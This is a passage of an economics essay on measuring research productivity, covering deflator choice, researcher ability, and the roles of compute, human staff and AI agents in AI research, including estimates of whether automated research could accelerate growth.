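g_A = α · (K/Y)^(θ/(1−θ)) · s · L

Technology no longer appears on the right-hand side. On a balanced growth path the ratio of capital to output is constant, and so is the share of output spent on research. A constant workforce therefore produces constant percentage growth. This is a fully endogenous economy, so a sensible measure of research productivity should be constant.

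Dividing g_A by R fails this test. As the economy grows, R grows with it, so research productivity would appear to fall when nothing has become harder. Dividing by R/w, where w is the wage, passes. The wage is a fixed fraction of output per worker, which rises in step with A on a balanced growth path. The first equation then becomes:

g_A = (α · w/A) × (R/w)

R/w is the effective number of researchers and α · w/A is research productivity. Both are constant, but only because w/A is constant, so the argument depends on pay growing in step with technology.

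The value of β therefore depends on the units used to measure research. When research is measured in goods, the equation is g_A = α · R · A^(−1), so β is 1, but when it is measured in people, β is 0. More generally, if wages are proportional to A, switching from goods to people lowers β by λ. The lower value includes the help that researchers get from a richer economy, which can afford to give each of them more equipment.

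The premise that wages keep pace with each product's technology is harder to justify in an economy that keeps adding new products, because wages could rise both from better products and from more of them. In a 1999 model by Howitt, the premise still holds because a fixed resource such as land becomes scarcer per person, which exactly cancels the gain from variety. Bloom and colleagues note that without an offset like this, wages would outgrow each product's technology. Research productivity would then rise in a fully endogenous economy, so a measured fall would be even stronger evidence against constant research productivity.

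The premise can fail badly for a single technology. Transistor counts, for example, grew far faster than wages. Dividing research spending by a wage can still test whether a fixed number of people could sustain steady growth, but the lab equipment model no longer justifies choosing a wage over any other deflator.

### Graduate income and GDP per person

The wage series is the average personal income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, from the government's Current Population Survey. Before 1991 the category was men with four or more years of college. Bloom and colleagues extend the series back into the 1930s by assuming that graduate income grew as fast as GDP per person. Because the series measures income rather than wages, it also depends on how many hours people work and what they earn from savings.

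As a check, they repeated all their calculations with GDP per person as the deflator. On a balanced growth path, it should also rise in step with technology. They describe the results as similar, which is fair for a test of constant research productivity. The differences matter more for r, as the crop estimates that count both seed and crop-protection research show:

| Crop | β with graduate income | β with GDP per person | r with graduate income | r with GDP per person |
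|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Soybeans | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Wheat | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

When research spending is divided by GDP per person instead of graduate income, the annual fall in research productivity shrinks by a little over one percentage point for every crop, so GDP per person evidently grew that much faster than graduate income between 1969 and 2009. The effect is proportionally largest for wheat, where effort grew most slowly. If the same gap applied to chips, r would rise from about 5.1 to 6.2.

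Neither deflator is clearly better. GDP per person may grow too fast, because it rises when a larger share of the population takes paid work, even if nobody's wage changes. Graduate income may grow too slowly if the average graduate has become less able.

### Falling ability

Bloom and colleagues say that dividing research spending by a wage adjusts for talent, but whether it does depends on which wage they use. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each, then hires 100 more who are half as productive and earn $50,000 each. Spending rises from $10 million to $15 million. Dividing that by the original wage gives 150 effective researchers, which is correct. Dividing it by the new average wage of $75,000 gives 200, which is the headcount, with no adjustment for talent.

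Ekerdt and Wu (2024) make this criticism of the study by Bloom and colleagues in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. They argue that the right deflator is the price of a fixed amount of ability, which can't be calculated from average pay without knowing how average ability has changed.

They estimate the change from American data on earnings. By their count, the number of researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. The people who joined may have been less able than those already there. Surveys that follow the same graduates over time support this, since those who leave research for other work earn less than those who stay. If the people most likely to move were only just suited to research, the marginal researcher is less able than the average one.

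Ekerdt and Wu combine this evidence with the growing spread of earnings since 1960 and conclude that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent. Nearly all of the decline comes from the expansion of college education. Graduates' career choices slightly raised average ability, because a smaller share of graduates went into research.

A fall of 49 percent over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year, so correcting for it has a large effect. Without the correction, Ekerdt and Wu measure effort by the number of researchers and get a β of 1.8 for the American economy, which is an r of about 0.56. The correction multiplies predicted long-run growth, and equivalently r, by 1.85. If that factor applies to the uncorrected figure, r rises to about 1.03.

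They call this part of the decline in research productivity transitional because it should end once researchers' share of the workforce stops growing. Ordinary duplication of work would continue as long as the number of researchers kept growing.

The 49 percent figure is less certain than the general point. The surveys that follow individuals began only in the 1990s, so Ekerdt and Wu infer what happened earlier from the spread of earnings. But earnings could also have become more unequal because employers began paying more for the same differences in ability. The model also assumes that the range of ability in the population is fixed, which rules out improvements from better schooling or health.

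*The Expansion of College Education in the United States*, a study of census data from 1940 to 1990, found only weak evidence that graduates became less able as their numbers grew. Men from generations with more graduates gained slightly less from a degree, but this explained only a small part of recent changes in graduates' pay advantage. This is evidence against the idea that researchers' ability halved mainly because college expanded, although the study covers graduates in general and stops in 1990. The direction of the bias is plausible, but a correction that nearly doubles r is probably towards the high end.

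### When research budgets raise researchers' pay

More money for research can also make researchers' pay grow faster than other graduates' pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) pointed out that most R&D spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists responds little to pay. When the American government spent more on research, a large part of the increase went into higher pay for existing researchers. The effect was strongest in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

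Those estimates concern government policy, so the 30 to 50 percent can't be applied to β. The same mechanism still makes β too high when researchers' pay grows faster than the graduate average. Suppose a field spends its whole budget on staff, the budget grows by 10 percent a year, and the field's technology improves by 3 percent a year. If graduate pay grows by 4 percent, effort appears to grow by 6 percent and r appears to be 0.5. But if researchers' pay grows by 6 percent, effort actually grows by 4 percent and r is 0.75.

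A single 20 percent jump in researchers' pay adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to the measured growth of research effort over 45 years, but 3.6 points a year over five. A temporary pay boom therefore distorts a study of AI that covers only a few years much more than it distorts long studies of crops and chips.

Using researchers' own pay as the deflator creates a different problem. If a company pays more because it has hired better people, part of the pay rise reflects extra research effort. Dividing spending by the higher pay removes that effort and makes the estimate of β too low.

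### Equipment prices and R&D price indexes

If equipment prices rise more slowly than wages, each dollar spent on equipment buys more than a wage deflator implies. Research effort then grows faster than measured, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimate of r is too high. Falling researcher ability and rising research pay bias the estimates in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

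An R&D price index accounts for equipment by averaging the prices of what laboratories buy, usually weighted by spending on each item. Official figures for "real" R&D spending often use a general price index instead, such as the GDP deflator. Soft Machines' estimate of the rising cost of doubling processor power also uses a general index.

The table below shows how much the choice can matter. In this example, research spending grows by 8 percent a year and the technology by 2 percent. Wages rise by 4 percent a year, equipment prices by 1 percent and general prices by 2 percent. Staff account for 60 percent of costs, and λ is 1.

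| Deflator | Growth of deflator | Growth of effort | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| R&D price index | 2.8% | 5.2% | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| General price index | 2.0% | 6.0% | 3.0 | 0.33 |

Deflating research spending by a general price index measures effort in goods, so measured research productivity falls even in the lab equipment model, where growth is fully endogenous. A general index is therefore unsuitable for testing whether research productivity is constant. An R&D price index is better than either alternative for estimating how technology responds to the inputs laboratories use, provided it measures only prices. If a statistical agency also lowers the index to allow for an assumed rise in researchers' productivity, measured effort will include some of the progress that r should explain.

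### Why a wage deflator fits AI badly

The lab equipment model gives little support for deflating AI research spending by a wage, because it requires w/A to stay constant. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year while pay rises by 10 percent, w/A falls by 63 percent. Research productivity measured with a wage would then fall sharply even if each unit of output spent on AI research kept adding the same amount to efficiency.

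Graduate income is also a poor guide to what AI companies pay. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao report in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* that American graduates' pay advantage over people with only a high school diploma grew from 1980 to about 2010, then stagnated and may have shrunk. If AI companies compete for a small pool of experienced researchers, Goolsbee's mechanism could raise those researchers' pay quickly without much effect on graduates' average income nationally. Deflating by graduate income would then overstate the growth of effort and make β too high.

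Falling compute prices have the opposite effect. AI companies spend heavily on compute, and if its price drops, the same budget pays for more experiments. Deflating spending by wages doesn't account for this, so it understates the growth of research effort and overstates r.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no existing deflator fits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly and wages don't. They would like AI companies to publish their total research spending each year, along with a deflator they build themselves.

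### Weighting inputs by their share of costs

Such a deflator needs weights for staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending when they calculate the growth of research effort. These weights come from an assumption about how companies choose their inputs.

Suppose research effort S depends on several inputs. Let e₁ be the percentage rise in effort from 1 percent more of input 1, and so on for the others. The growth of effort is then:

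g_S = e₁ · g₁ + e₂ · g₂ + …

Nobody can observe e₁ and e₂ directly, but spending can reveal them. If a company gets its research done as cheaply as possible, the last dollar it spends on compute adds as much effort as the last dollar it spends on staff. Otherwise it could get more research for the same money by moving a dollar from one to the other. Call this common amount m. One more unit of input 1, at price p₁, then adds m · p₁ to effort. Multiplying by the quantity X₁ and dividing by S turns this into percentages:

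e₁ = m · p₁ · X₁ / S

Since p₁ · X₁ is what the company spends on input 1, each e is proportional to spending on that input. If doubling every input doubles effort, the e's add up to 1, so each must equal the input's share of total cost. (Assuming that effort doubles is harmless, because λ in the idea production function can absorb any duplication.)

Growth in spending on an input is the growth of its price plus the growth of its quantity. Adding up across inputs, with cost shares as weights, gives a second way to calculate the same thing:

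g_S = growth of total spending − (share₁ × price growth₁ + share₂ × price growth₂ + …)

The bracketed term is the growth of the deflator. The first formula uses data on staff and compute, and the second uses data on spending and prices.

### An example

Suppose an AI company's research spending quadruples in a year while algorithmic efficiency triples. Wages rise by 10 percent, the price of compute falls by 30 percent, and compute accounts for two-thirds of costs. These numbers are invented except for the cost split, which is close to an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

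Dividing all spending by wages, effort grows by a factor of 4/1.1, or about 3.6, and:

r = ln 3 / ln(4/1.1) = 1.10/1.29 ≈ 0.85

With the mixed index, the logarithm of the deflator changes by:

⅓ × ln 1.1 + ⅔ × ln 0.7 ≈ −0.21

This is a fall of about 19 percent, so the logarithm of effort rises by 1.39 + 0.21 = 1.59, which is 4.9-fold growth. Then r is 1.10/1.59, or about 0.69. With λ at 1, β is about 1.45 instead of 1.18.

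Counting the inputs directly gives the same answer. If the cost shares stay the same, staff effort grows 3.6-fold and compute 5.7-fold, and the weighted average of their growth rates is 1.59. r would be 0.85 if only staff mattered and 0.63 if only compute did, so any choice of weights keeps it within that range.

The result changes if researchers' pay doubles and the extra money brings no extra ability:

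| Deflator | Change in deflator | Growth of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate pay, up 10% | +10% | 3.6-fold | 0.85 |
| Mixed index, researchers' pay up 10% | −19% | 4.9-fold | 0.69 |
| Researchers' pay, doubled | +100% | 2.0-fold | 1.58 |
| Mixed index, researchers' pay doubled | −1% | 4.0-fold | 0.79 |

Dividing the whole budget by the doubled pay gives an r far above 1, because it treats compute as though its price had doubled too. The mixed index raises r only from 0.69 to 0.79. Using the correct wage but ignoring compute can therefore produce a larger error than using the wrong wage.

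The example also depends on compute getting cheaper. If a chip shortage raised compute prices by 10 percent, the same increase as wages, the mixed index would also give 0.85.

### When companies don't minimise costs

A company may be unable to buy as many chips as it wants at the going price. An extra dollar of compute would then add more research than an extra dollar of staff, so compute's share of costs understates its importance. If compute is also the faster-growing input, effort grows faster than the index shows and the estimate of r is too high. Long contracts can cause a similar problem by committing a company to chips it ordered for different research plans.

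Cunningham and colleagues respond that even when companies don't minimise costs, their spending still reflects what they believe each input is worth. That is a reasonable answer for companies that misjudge an input's value, but not for a company that knows it needs more chips and can't get them. The resulting error is limited as long as staff and compute grow at similar rates. Cost shares can also change quickly, depending partly on how easily compute can replace labour, so a calculation over several years needs new weights each year.

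Headcounts and chip counts don't need a deflator, and Cunningham and colleagues use them in their own estimate of r. But a headcount treats all staff as equally able, which brings back the problem of ability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish staff numbers by seniority, and separately for researchers and engineers, so that each group can be a separate input in the formula. Suppose a company has 100 senior researchers earning $1 million each and 100 juniors earning $100,000 each, and hires 200 more juniors. Its headcount doubles, but if each group is weighted by its share of the payroll, effort from staff rises by only about a fifth. Using the headcount would make the estimate of r much too low.

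## Compute and AI labour as research inputs

Studies of economic growth usually treat research effort as a single quantity. This matters little in fields where researchers need only modest equipment. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson note in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* that American universities spend only about 4 percent of their direct research budgets on equipment and software. In AI research, however, testing an idea usually means training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent.

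AI research has at least two inputs, labour and experimental compute. An estimate that counts only people attributes to them progress that also depended on more chips. This error matters most if AI systems multiply the labour while the number of chips stays the same.

### Counting only people

Suppose that research effort combines experimental compute E and labour L:

S = E^γ · L^(1−γ)

The exponent γ is compute's weight in research effort. If γ is two-thirds, 1 percent more compute raises effort by about 0.67 percent, and 1 percent more labour raises it by about 0.33 percent. Effort grows at the weighted average of the growth rates of compute and labour.

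Besides their estimates from publication data, Ho and Whitfill used this method to estimate r from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They put continuous annual growth rates at 1.3 for compute (a 3.7-fold rise each year), 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold) and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency (threefold). They weighted compute by its share of research costs. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raised the share to about 75 percent, so they settled on two-thirds.

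If labour is the only input, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. With both inputs, effort grows by ⅔ × 1.3 (compute) + ⅓ × 0.85 (labour) = 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. This is the return to increasing compute and labour together. Labour accounts for a third of it, about 0.32, so 1 percent more researchers with the same compute would eventually raise efficiency by only 0.32 percent, about a quarter of what the labour-only estimate implies.

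Suppose that AI systems do all the research, their number doubles whenever A doubles, and experimental compute stays fixed. With λ at 1, the labour-only estimate implies that the growth rate of A rises by about 17 percent with each doubling of A, while the two-input estimate implies that it falls by about 39 percent. The same data can therefore imply an acceleration or a slowdown, depending on whether the estimate includes compute.

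Labour's part of r stays below 1 over a wide range of weights for compute. It is 0.40 if compute's weight is 59 percent and 0.23 if it is 75 percent. With these growth rates, it would exceed 1 only if compute's weight were below about 16 percent. A bigger worry is that Ho and Whitfill estimate compute growth from OpenAI's spending, which understates the growth in quantity if compute got cheaper. If the price fell by 30 percent a year, r would be about 0.79 for both inputs combined and 0.26 for labour alone.

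Ho and Whitfill also divide their estimates from publication data by three, which lowers the central values from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Dividing by three is correct if publications track total research effort. If publications track only the number of people, the correction also depends on how fast compute grew, and with the OpenAI figures the divisor would be four.

### How easily labour can replace compute

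A fixed weight for compute builds in an assumption about how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1 percent. The formula above assumes that σ is 1. A more general version allows any value:

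S = [γ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and effort reaches a ceiling however much labour a company adds. The table shows how much effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with compute starting at two-thirds of costs. It also gives the condition for growth to accelerate once AI systems can replace human researchers completely, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

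| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling on effort | Growth accelerates if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | β is negative |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | β is negative |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | none | (1 − γ) · r is above 1 |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 20 | none | r is above 1 |

If σ is below 1, adding more AI researchers soon stops increasing research effort. Growth can then accelerate only if β is negative, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The figure of 0.32 for labour applies only when σ is exactly 1.

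### Two estimates of substitution

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company gets its research done as cheaply as possible, its ratio of compute to labour follows the relative price of the two:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

They fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and allowed for permanent differences between companies. The slope, which estimates σ, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies responded by using so much more of it per employee that labour's share of costs fell.

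In the alternative version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If those models need ten times as much compute, so does each experiment. The same calculation then gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. The result changes because the price of an experiment now depends on the size of the models. Compute got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as one would expect if labour couldn't replace them.

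Neither estimate is very informative. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year. That ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Both estimates would be biased if the true ratio changed over time, but not if the assumed ratio was wrong by a constant factor, which would change only the constant in the equation.

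The assumption is especially damaging to the version based on experiments, because it makes the number of experiments the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The research compute figures drop out of it because they are a fixed fraction of training compute, which is also a control variable on the other side of the equation. The estimate therefore depends only on whether companies employed fewer people when wages were high relative to compute prices, given how much compute they used for training. They didn't, so the estimated σ is about 0.

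Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the higher estimate, arguing that adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change it if the model is correct. But training compute is already built into their figures for research compute, so adding it would probably change the estimate even if the model were correct.

They also repeated the calculation with other samples and data. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gave estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. Starting in 2020 lowered the higher estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where labour can't replace compute indefinitely. It is also so close to 1 that we can't really tell from the data which case holds.

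### Companies that respond to more than prices

Whitfill and Wu's method works only if companies minimise their costs and changes in relative prices explain their choices. But AI companies also had reasons other than price to buy compute. Between 2014 and 2024, while compute was getting cheaper, many researchers became convinced that larger models would keep getting better.

Suppose that the price of compute relative to wages halves and a company quadruples its compute per employee. The method gives a σ of 2, since the ratio doubled twice while the price halved once. But if the company would have doubled its compute per employee even at the old prices, because it had learned that larger experiments were worth running, the true σ is 1.

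Chip shortages have the opposite effect, because a company that wants to respond to cheaper compute but can't get enough chips will appear less willing to substitute compute for labour than it is. Whitfill and Wu also note that Nvidia's dominance keeps the market for AI chips from being competitive, although they cite evidence that renting and owning chips cost about the same.

A third factor could also raise both wages and the use of compute. For example, if researchers learn to use chips more effectively, companies may pay them more and give them more chips. To correct for this, Whitfill and Wu used only the variation in relative prices that local wages for skilled workers predicted. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 and 0.13. But if local wages rose during the same years that companies were scaling up their models, this correction doesn't separate the two.

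Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They add that nobody knows whether larger training runs require larger experiments, and the two versions differ in whether they assume this.

### Earlier evidence from computer vision

Besiroglu and colleagues used data on individual AI models instead of companies' budgets. They collected the compute use and performance of 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021 and tested on two standard tasks, labelling photographs and locating objects in them. They trained a neural network to estimate the skill and experience of each model's authors from publication data, then estimated how much compute and people each contributed to progress.

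They conclude that companies doing research with deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering. Equipment and software make up around 6 percent of university research spending in those fields, so the fivefold figure suggests a weight of very roughly 30 percent for compute. With that weight, Ho and Whitfill's growth rates would give an r of about 1.1 for both inputs and 0.78 for labour. This would strengthen the case for acceleration, but r for labour alone would still be below 1.

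More training compute also directly improves a published model's performance, even without new ideas. The estimate therefore mixes the value of compute for testing ideas with its value for training larger models. It is also based mostly on projects smaller than those at today's leading companies, so 30 percent may be too low for those companies.

In Besiroglu and colleagues' model, widespread adoption of deep learning, which uses compute heavily, would raise US productivity growth to between 1.7 and 2 times its historical average. Growth would rise because investment can increase compute much faster than population growth can increase the number of scientists. A large weight on compute therefore speeds up progress while companies keep buying chips, but makes it harder for AI labour to sustain progress without more chips.

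### Why compute might not be a bottleneck

People who doubt that a shortage of compute will hold back automated research point out that researchers can use compute more carefully. Whitfill and Wu mention better experimental design, better choices of what to test, and small experiments that guide larger ones. If results from a model a thousandth the size of the largest are reliable, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change their condition for acceleration. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, the same chips could run a growing number of useful tests.

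Their estimates also treat all labour as equally good. A company that doubles its staff may get twice as many ideas of the same quality, whereas a more capable AI researcher might have better ideas and waste fewer experiments. Past hiring is a poor guide to the effect of such AI researchers because companies could never hire large numbers of researchers far better than the best people in the field.

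Another argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If doubling A lets a company train the same experimental model with half the compute, a fixed stock of chips can support both twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so it no longer matters how easily one can replace the other. The relevant figure from Ho and Whitfill's calculation is then 0.96 instead of labour's 0.32. If the effective supply of experiments grew at only half the percentage rate of A, the figure would be about 0.64.

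This argument is strongest for small experiments that test general improvements, and weaker if a new method has to work at the scale of the largest models. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, efficiency gains don't increase the number of experiments, because a company also uses them to make its largest models more capable. The company could avoid this for a while by testing ideas on models of a fixed capability, but methods that help those models may not help larger ones. Even in the most favourable version of the argument, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 0.96 is slightly below 1, the threshold for acceleration.

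### AI labour as a third input

AI systems that help with research also run on compute, but they do the work of labour when they write code, start experiments and look for errors. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models, reports that the share of the company's research compute going to coding inference (running trained models to help write code) rose 100-fold in six months. Over the same period, the company's internal use of AI agents, measured in the units of text they process, rose about 22-fold. OpenAI cautioned that these figures don't measure research progress on their own.

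A share can't exceed 100 percent, so coding inference must have used at most 1 percent of research compute at the start of those six months. This supports leaving AI labour out of estimates for earlier years. The share also can't keep growing this fast indefinitely.

When AI labour grows this fast, its estimated contribution to research effort depends on when its share of research spending, which serves as its weight, is measured. Suppose that this share rises from 0.1 to 10 percent in six months, while total spending and prices stay roughly the same. If the opening share is used for the whole period, AI labour adds only 0.5 percent to research effort. If the closing share is used, it adds 58 percent. Updating the share continuously gives about 10 percent, which is the most sensible answer. For comparison, Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for staff and experimental compute imply that effort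 rises by about 78 percent in six months.

AI labour and experiments also use the same chips. If AI systems did all the research and the weights stayed at one-third for labour and two-thirds for experiments, a company would get the most research from a fixed stock of chips by using a third of them to run AI researchers. Using more would produce more ideas but leave too little compute to test them.

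### What this does to headcount

A headcount of employees leaves out the work done by the AI agents they run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours than people in June 2026, but by mid-August logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT about OpenAI's follow-up report, gives an increase from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous operation.

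A day of work by an agent is clearly not worth a day of work by a person. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of attempts at writing code for the systems that run its models. It also asked researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's headcount or compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of headcount and 30 percent of compute.

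These answers allow a rough estimate of how much work the agents contribute. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.67 people. Dividing the extra 0.67 by 5.7 agent-workdays shows that each agent-workday adds about 12 percent of a person's workday. This estimate combines a median answer with average usage figures, and the survey had only 101 participants, so the true value could easily be half or twice as large.

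With that value, the increase from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays would raise the labour each researcher supplies by about 57 percent. If this happened within a year, and the other growth rates matched Ho and Whitfill's, effort would grow by about 1.30 a year instead of 1.15, and r would be 0.85 instead of 0.96. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, r would be about 0.67. Counting only staff overestimates r, though by less than one might expect from the growth in agent use. This assumes that algorithmic efficiency still triples each year. If agents have also sped up efficiency growth, that growth needs to be estimated over the same months as the increase in agent use.

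The survey also provides a check on compute's weight that doesn't depend on companies minimising costs. If losing 40 percent of staff and losing 30 percent of compute do equal damage, and σ is 1, then:

0.6^(1−γ) = 0.7^γ

This gives a γ of about 0.59, the same as compute's share of spending in OpenAI's 2024 budget. Both figures are rough, so the match is partly luck, but it still suggests that researchers consider compute at least as important as colleagues.

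Agents may remain unable to do some research tasks, however many agents a company runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI provides more research labour from the same chips, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that need a person. If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the human tasks become a bottleneck even when there is plenty of compute for experiments. The model deliberately leaves out experimental compute, whereas Whitfill and Wu include it but assume that AI can replace people in every task. Real research could be limited by both experimental compute and the tasks that only people can do.

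### Randomised compute budgets

Data from normal operations can't easily show whether compute or labour is limiting research. Help Net Security reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. But researchers were using more agents and had more compute at the same time, so either could explain the increase.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve algorithms. Random assignment would remove the main problem with Whitfill and Wu's data, which is that a team may receive more chips because it has better ideas or greater faith in large models. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, small experiments can replace large ones and compute is less of a bottleneck. Few organisations could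 afford such tests at the scale of the largest models.

Cunningham and colleagues would vary both labour and experimental compute at random, but note that this is expensive. They suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour in place of human labour. A company could also give a team ten times as many AI agents for a few months, which it could hardly do with people, and such large changes make σ easier to estimate. When compute is two-thirds of costs, doubling labour multiplies effort by 1.20 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.30 if σ is 2.58, a difference that an experiment could detect only with very precise measurements of progress. Multiplying labour by ten multiplies effort by 1.4 in the first case and by 3.2 in the second.

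The cheapest option on their list is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The inputs are complements if the first two answers multiply to less than the third, and substitutes if they multiply to more. For example, if doubling researchers gives 1.2 times the progress, doubling compute gives 1.5 times and doubling both gives 2 times, the inputs are complements, because 1.2 times 1.5 is only 1.8. Managers' guesses would be much weaker evidence than an experiment, particularly about a research workforce hundreds of times larger than any they have managed.

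## Separating research from other causes of progress

Dividing a technology's growth by the growth of research effort attributes all the progress to research. But farmers also raise yields by using more fertiliser, and fewer people die of heart disease when fewer people smoke. AI systems also improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and better data.

### How other causes change r

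Suppose that A = B · N, where research improves B but has no effect on N. Their growth rates then add up:

g_A = g_B + g_N

If research accounts for a constant share of growth, the correct r is the measured r multiplied by that share. If the share is one half, a measured r of 0.6 becomes 0.3. The measured fall in research productivity stays the same, because the correction is the same in every year.

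A change over time in the share of growth that comes from research also distorts the trend. The table shows a hypothetical technology that grows by 2 percent a year for forty years while research effort quadruples. It applies the idea production function only to the part of growth that comes from research, with λ at 1.

| Research's share of growth | Fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
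| All of it | 4-fold | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| Half throughout | 4-fold | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Falls steadily from three-quarters to a quarter | 12-fold | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| Rises steadily from a quarter to three-quarters | 1.3-fold | 0.7 | 1.39 |

Research accounts for half of total growth in each of the last three rows, yet r ranges from 0.16 to 1.39. Knowing research's average share of growth is therefore not enough to correct an estimate of r.

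### National productivity

Guzey and colleagues argue that economists should never use TFP to measure innovation. In the data Bloom and colleagues used, American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Dividing the negative TFP growth rate by research effort gives negative research productivity, which would imply that research made technology worse.

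Those years run from just before an oil crisis to the bottom of a recession, so they are an unusually bad period to choose. Guzey and colleagues respond that if a recession can lower TFP while technology improves, economists shouldn't credit technology with the growth in good times. They also give examples that last much longer than a recession. Italy's TFP was 5 percent lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its real GDP per person had doubled. French TFP was lower in 2019 than in 2001. Neither country was using worse technology at the end of these periods, so something else must have held TFP down.

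TFP also misses much of the value of free products. Encyclopaedia Britannica's sales counted towards GDP until it stopped printing in 2012, but Wikipedia, which largely replaced it, has almost no sales. Guzey and colleagues add that many of the most talented graduates now work for companies like Google, whose main products are free. If research has shifted towards products that TFP misses, part of the measured decline in research productivity isn't real.

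TFP grew by 1.82 percent a year in the 1930s and 1.01 percent a year in the 2000s, while research effort rose 23-fold. If research productivity had stayed constant, TFP would have grown by about 42 percent a year in the 2000s. Free software could not plausibly account for a difference that large, so the constant-productivity hypothesis fails even if the critique is right.

Mismeasured growth does matter for r, however. If the growth missed by official figures had risen steadily from zero in the 1930s to one percentage point in the 2000s, research productivity would have fallen about 21-fold instead of 41-fold, and r would be about 0.48 instead of 0.29. Accounting for reallocation would lower r. If a quarter of TFP growth always came from moving workers and capital to better uses, r would be 0.22 instead of 0.29.

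### Fertiliser, planting density and pests

Smoothing the yield data removes most of the effect of year-to-year weather, but not the effect of gradual changes in climate or farming practices. If fertiliser and denser planting had always accounted for half the growth in corn yields, the r for corn would be 0.11 instead of 0.22. But farmers can't keep increasing fertiliser indefinitely, so it probably contributed more in the earlier decades. Research's share of growth would then have risen, and research productivity would have fallen less than it seems.

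Credit for progress can't always be divided neatly, because the effect of one cause can depend on another. For example, modern corn varieties tolerate crowding better than older ones. Suppose that sparsely planted fields yield 100 bushels an acre with old seed and 110 with new seed, while densely planted fields yield 100 and 150. The new seed then adds 10 bushels at the low density but 50 at the high density. Switching from old seed planted sparsely to new seed planted densely raises the yield by 50 bushels, and no calculation can determine how much of that gain came from the seed.

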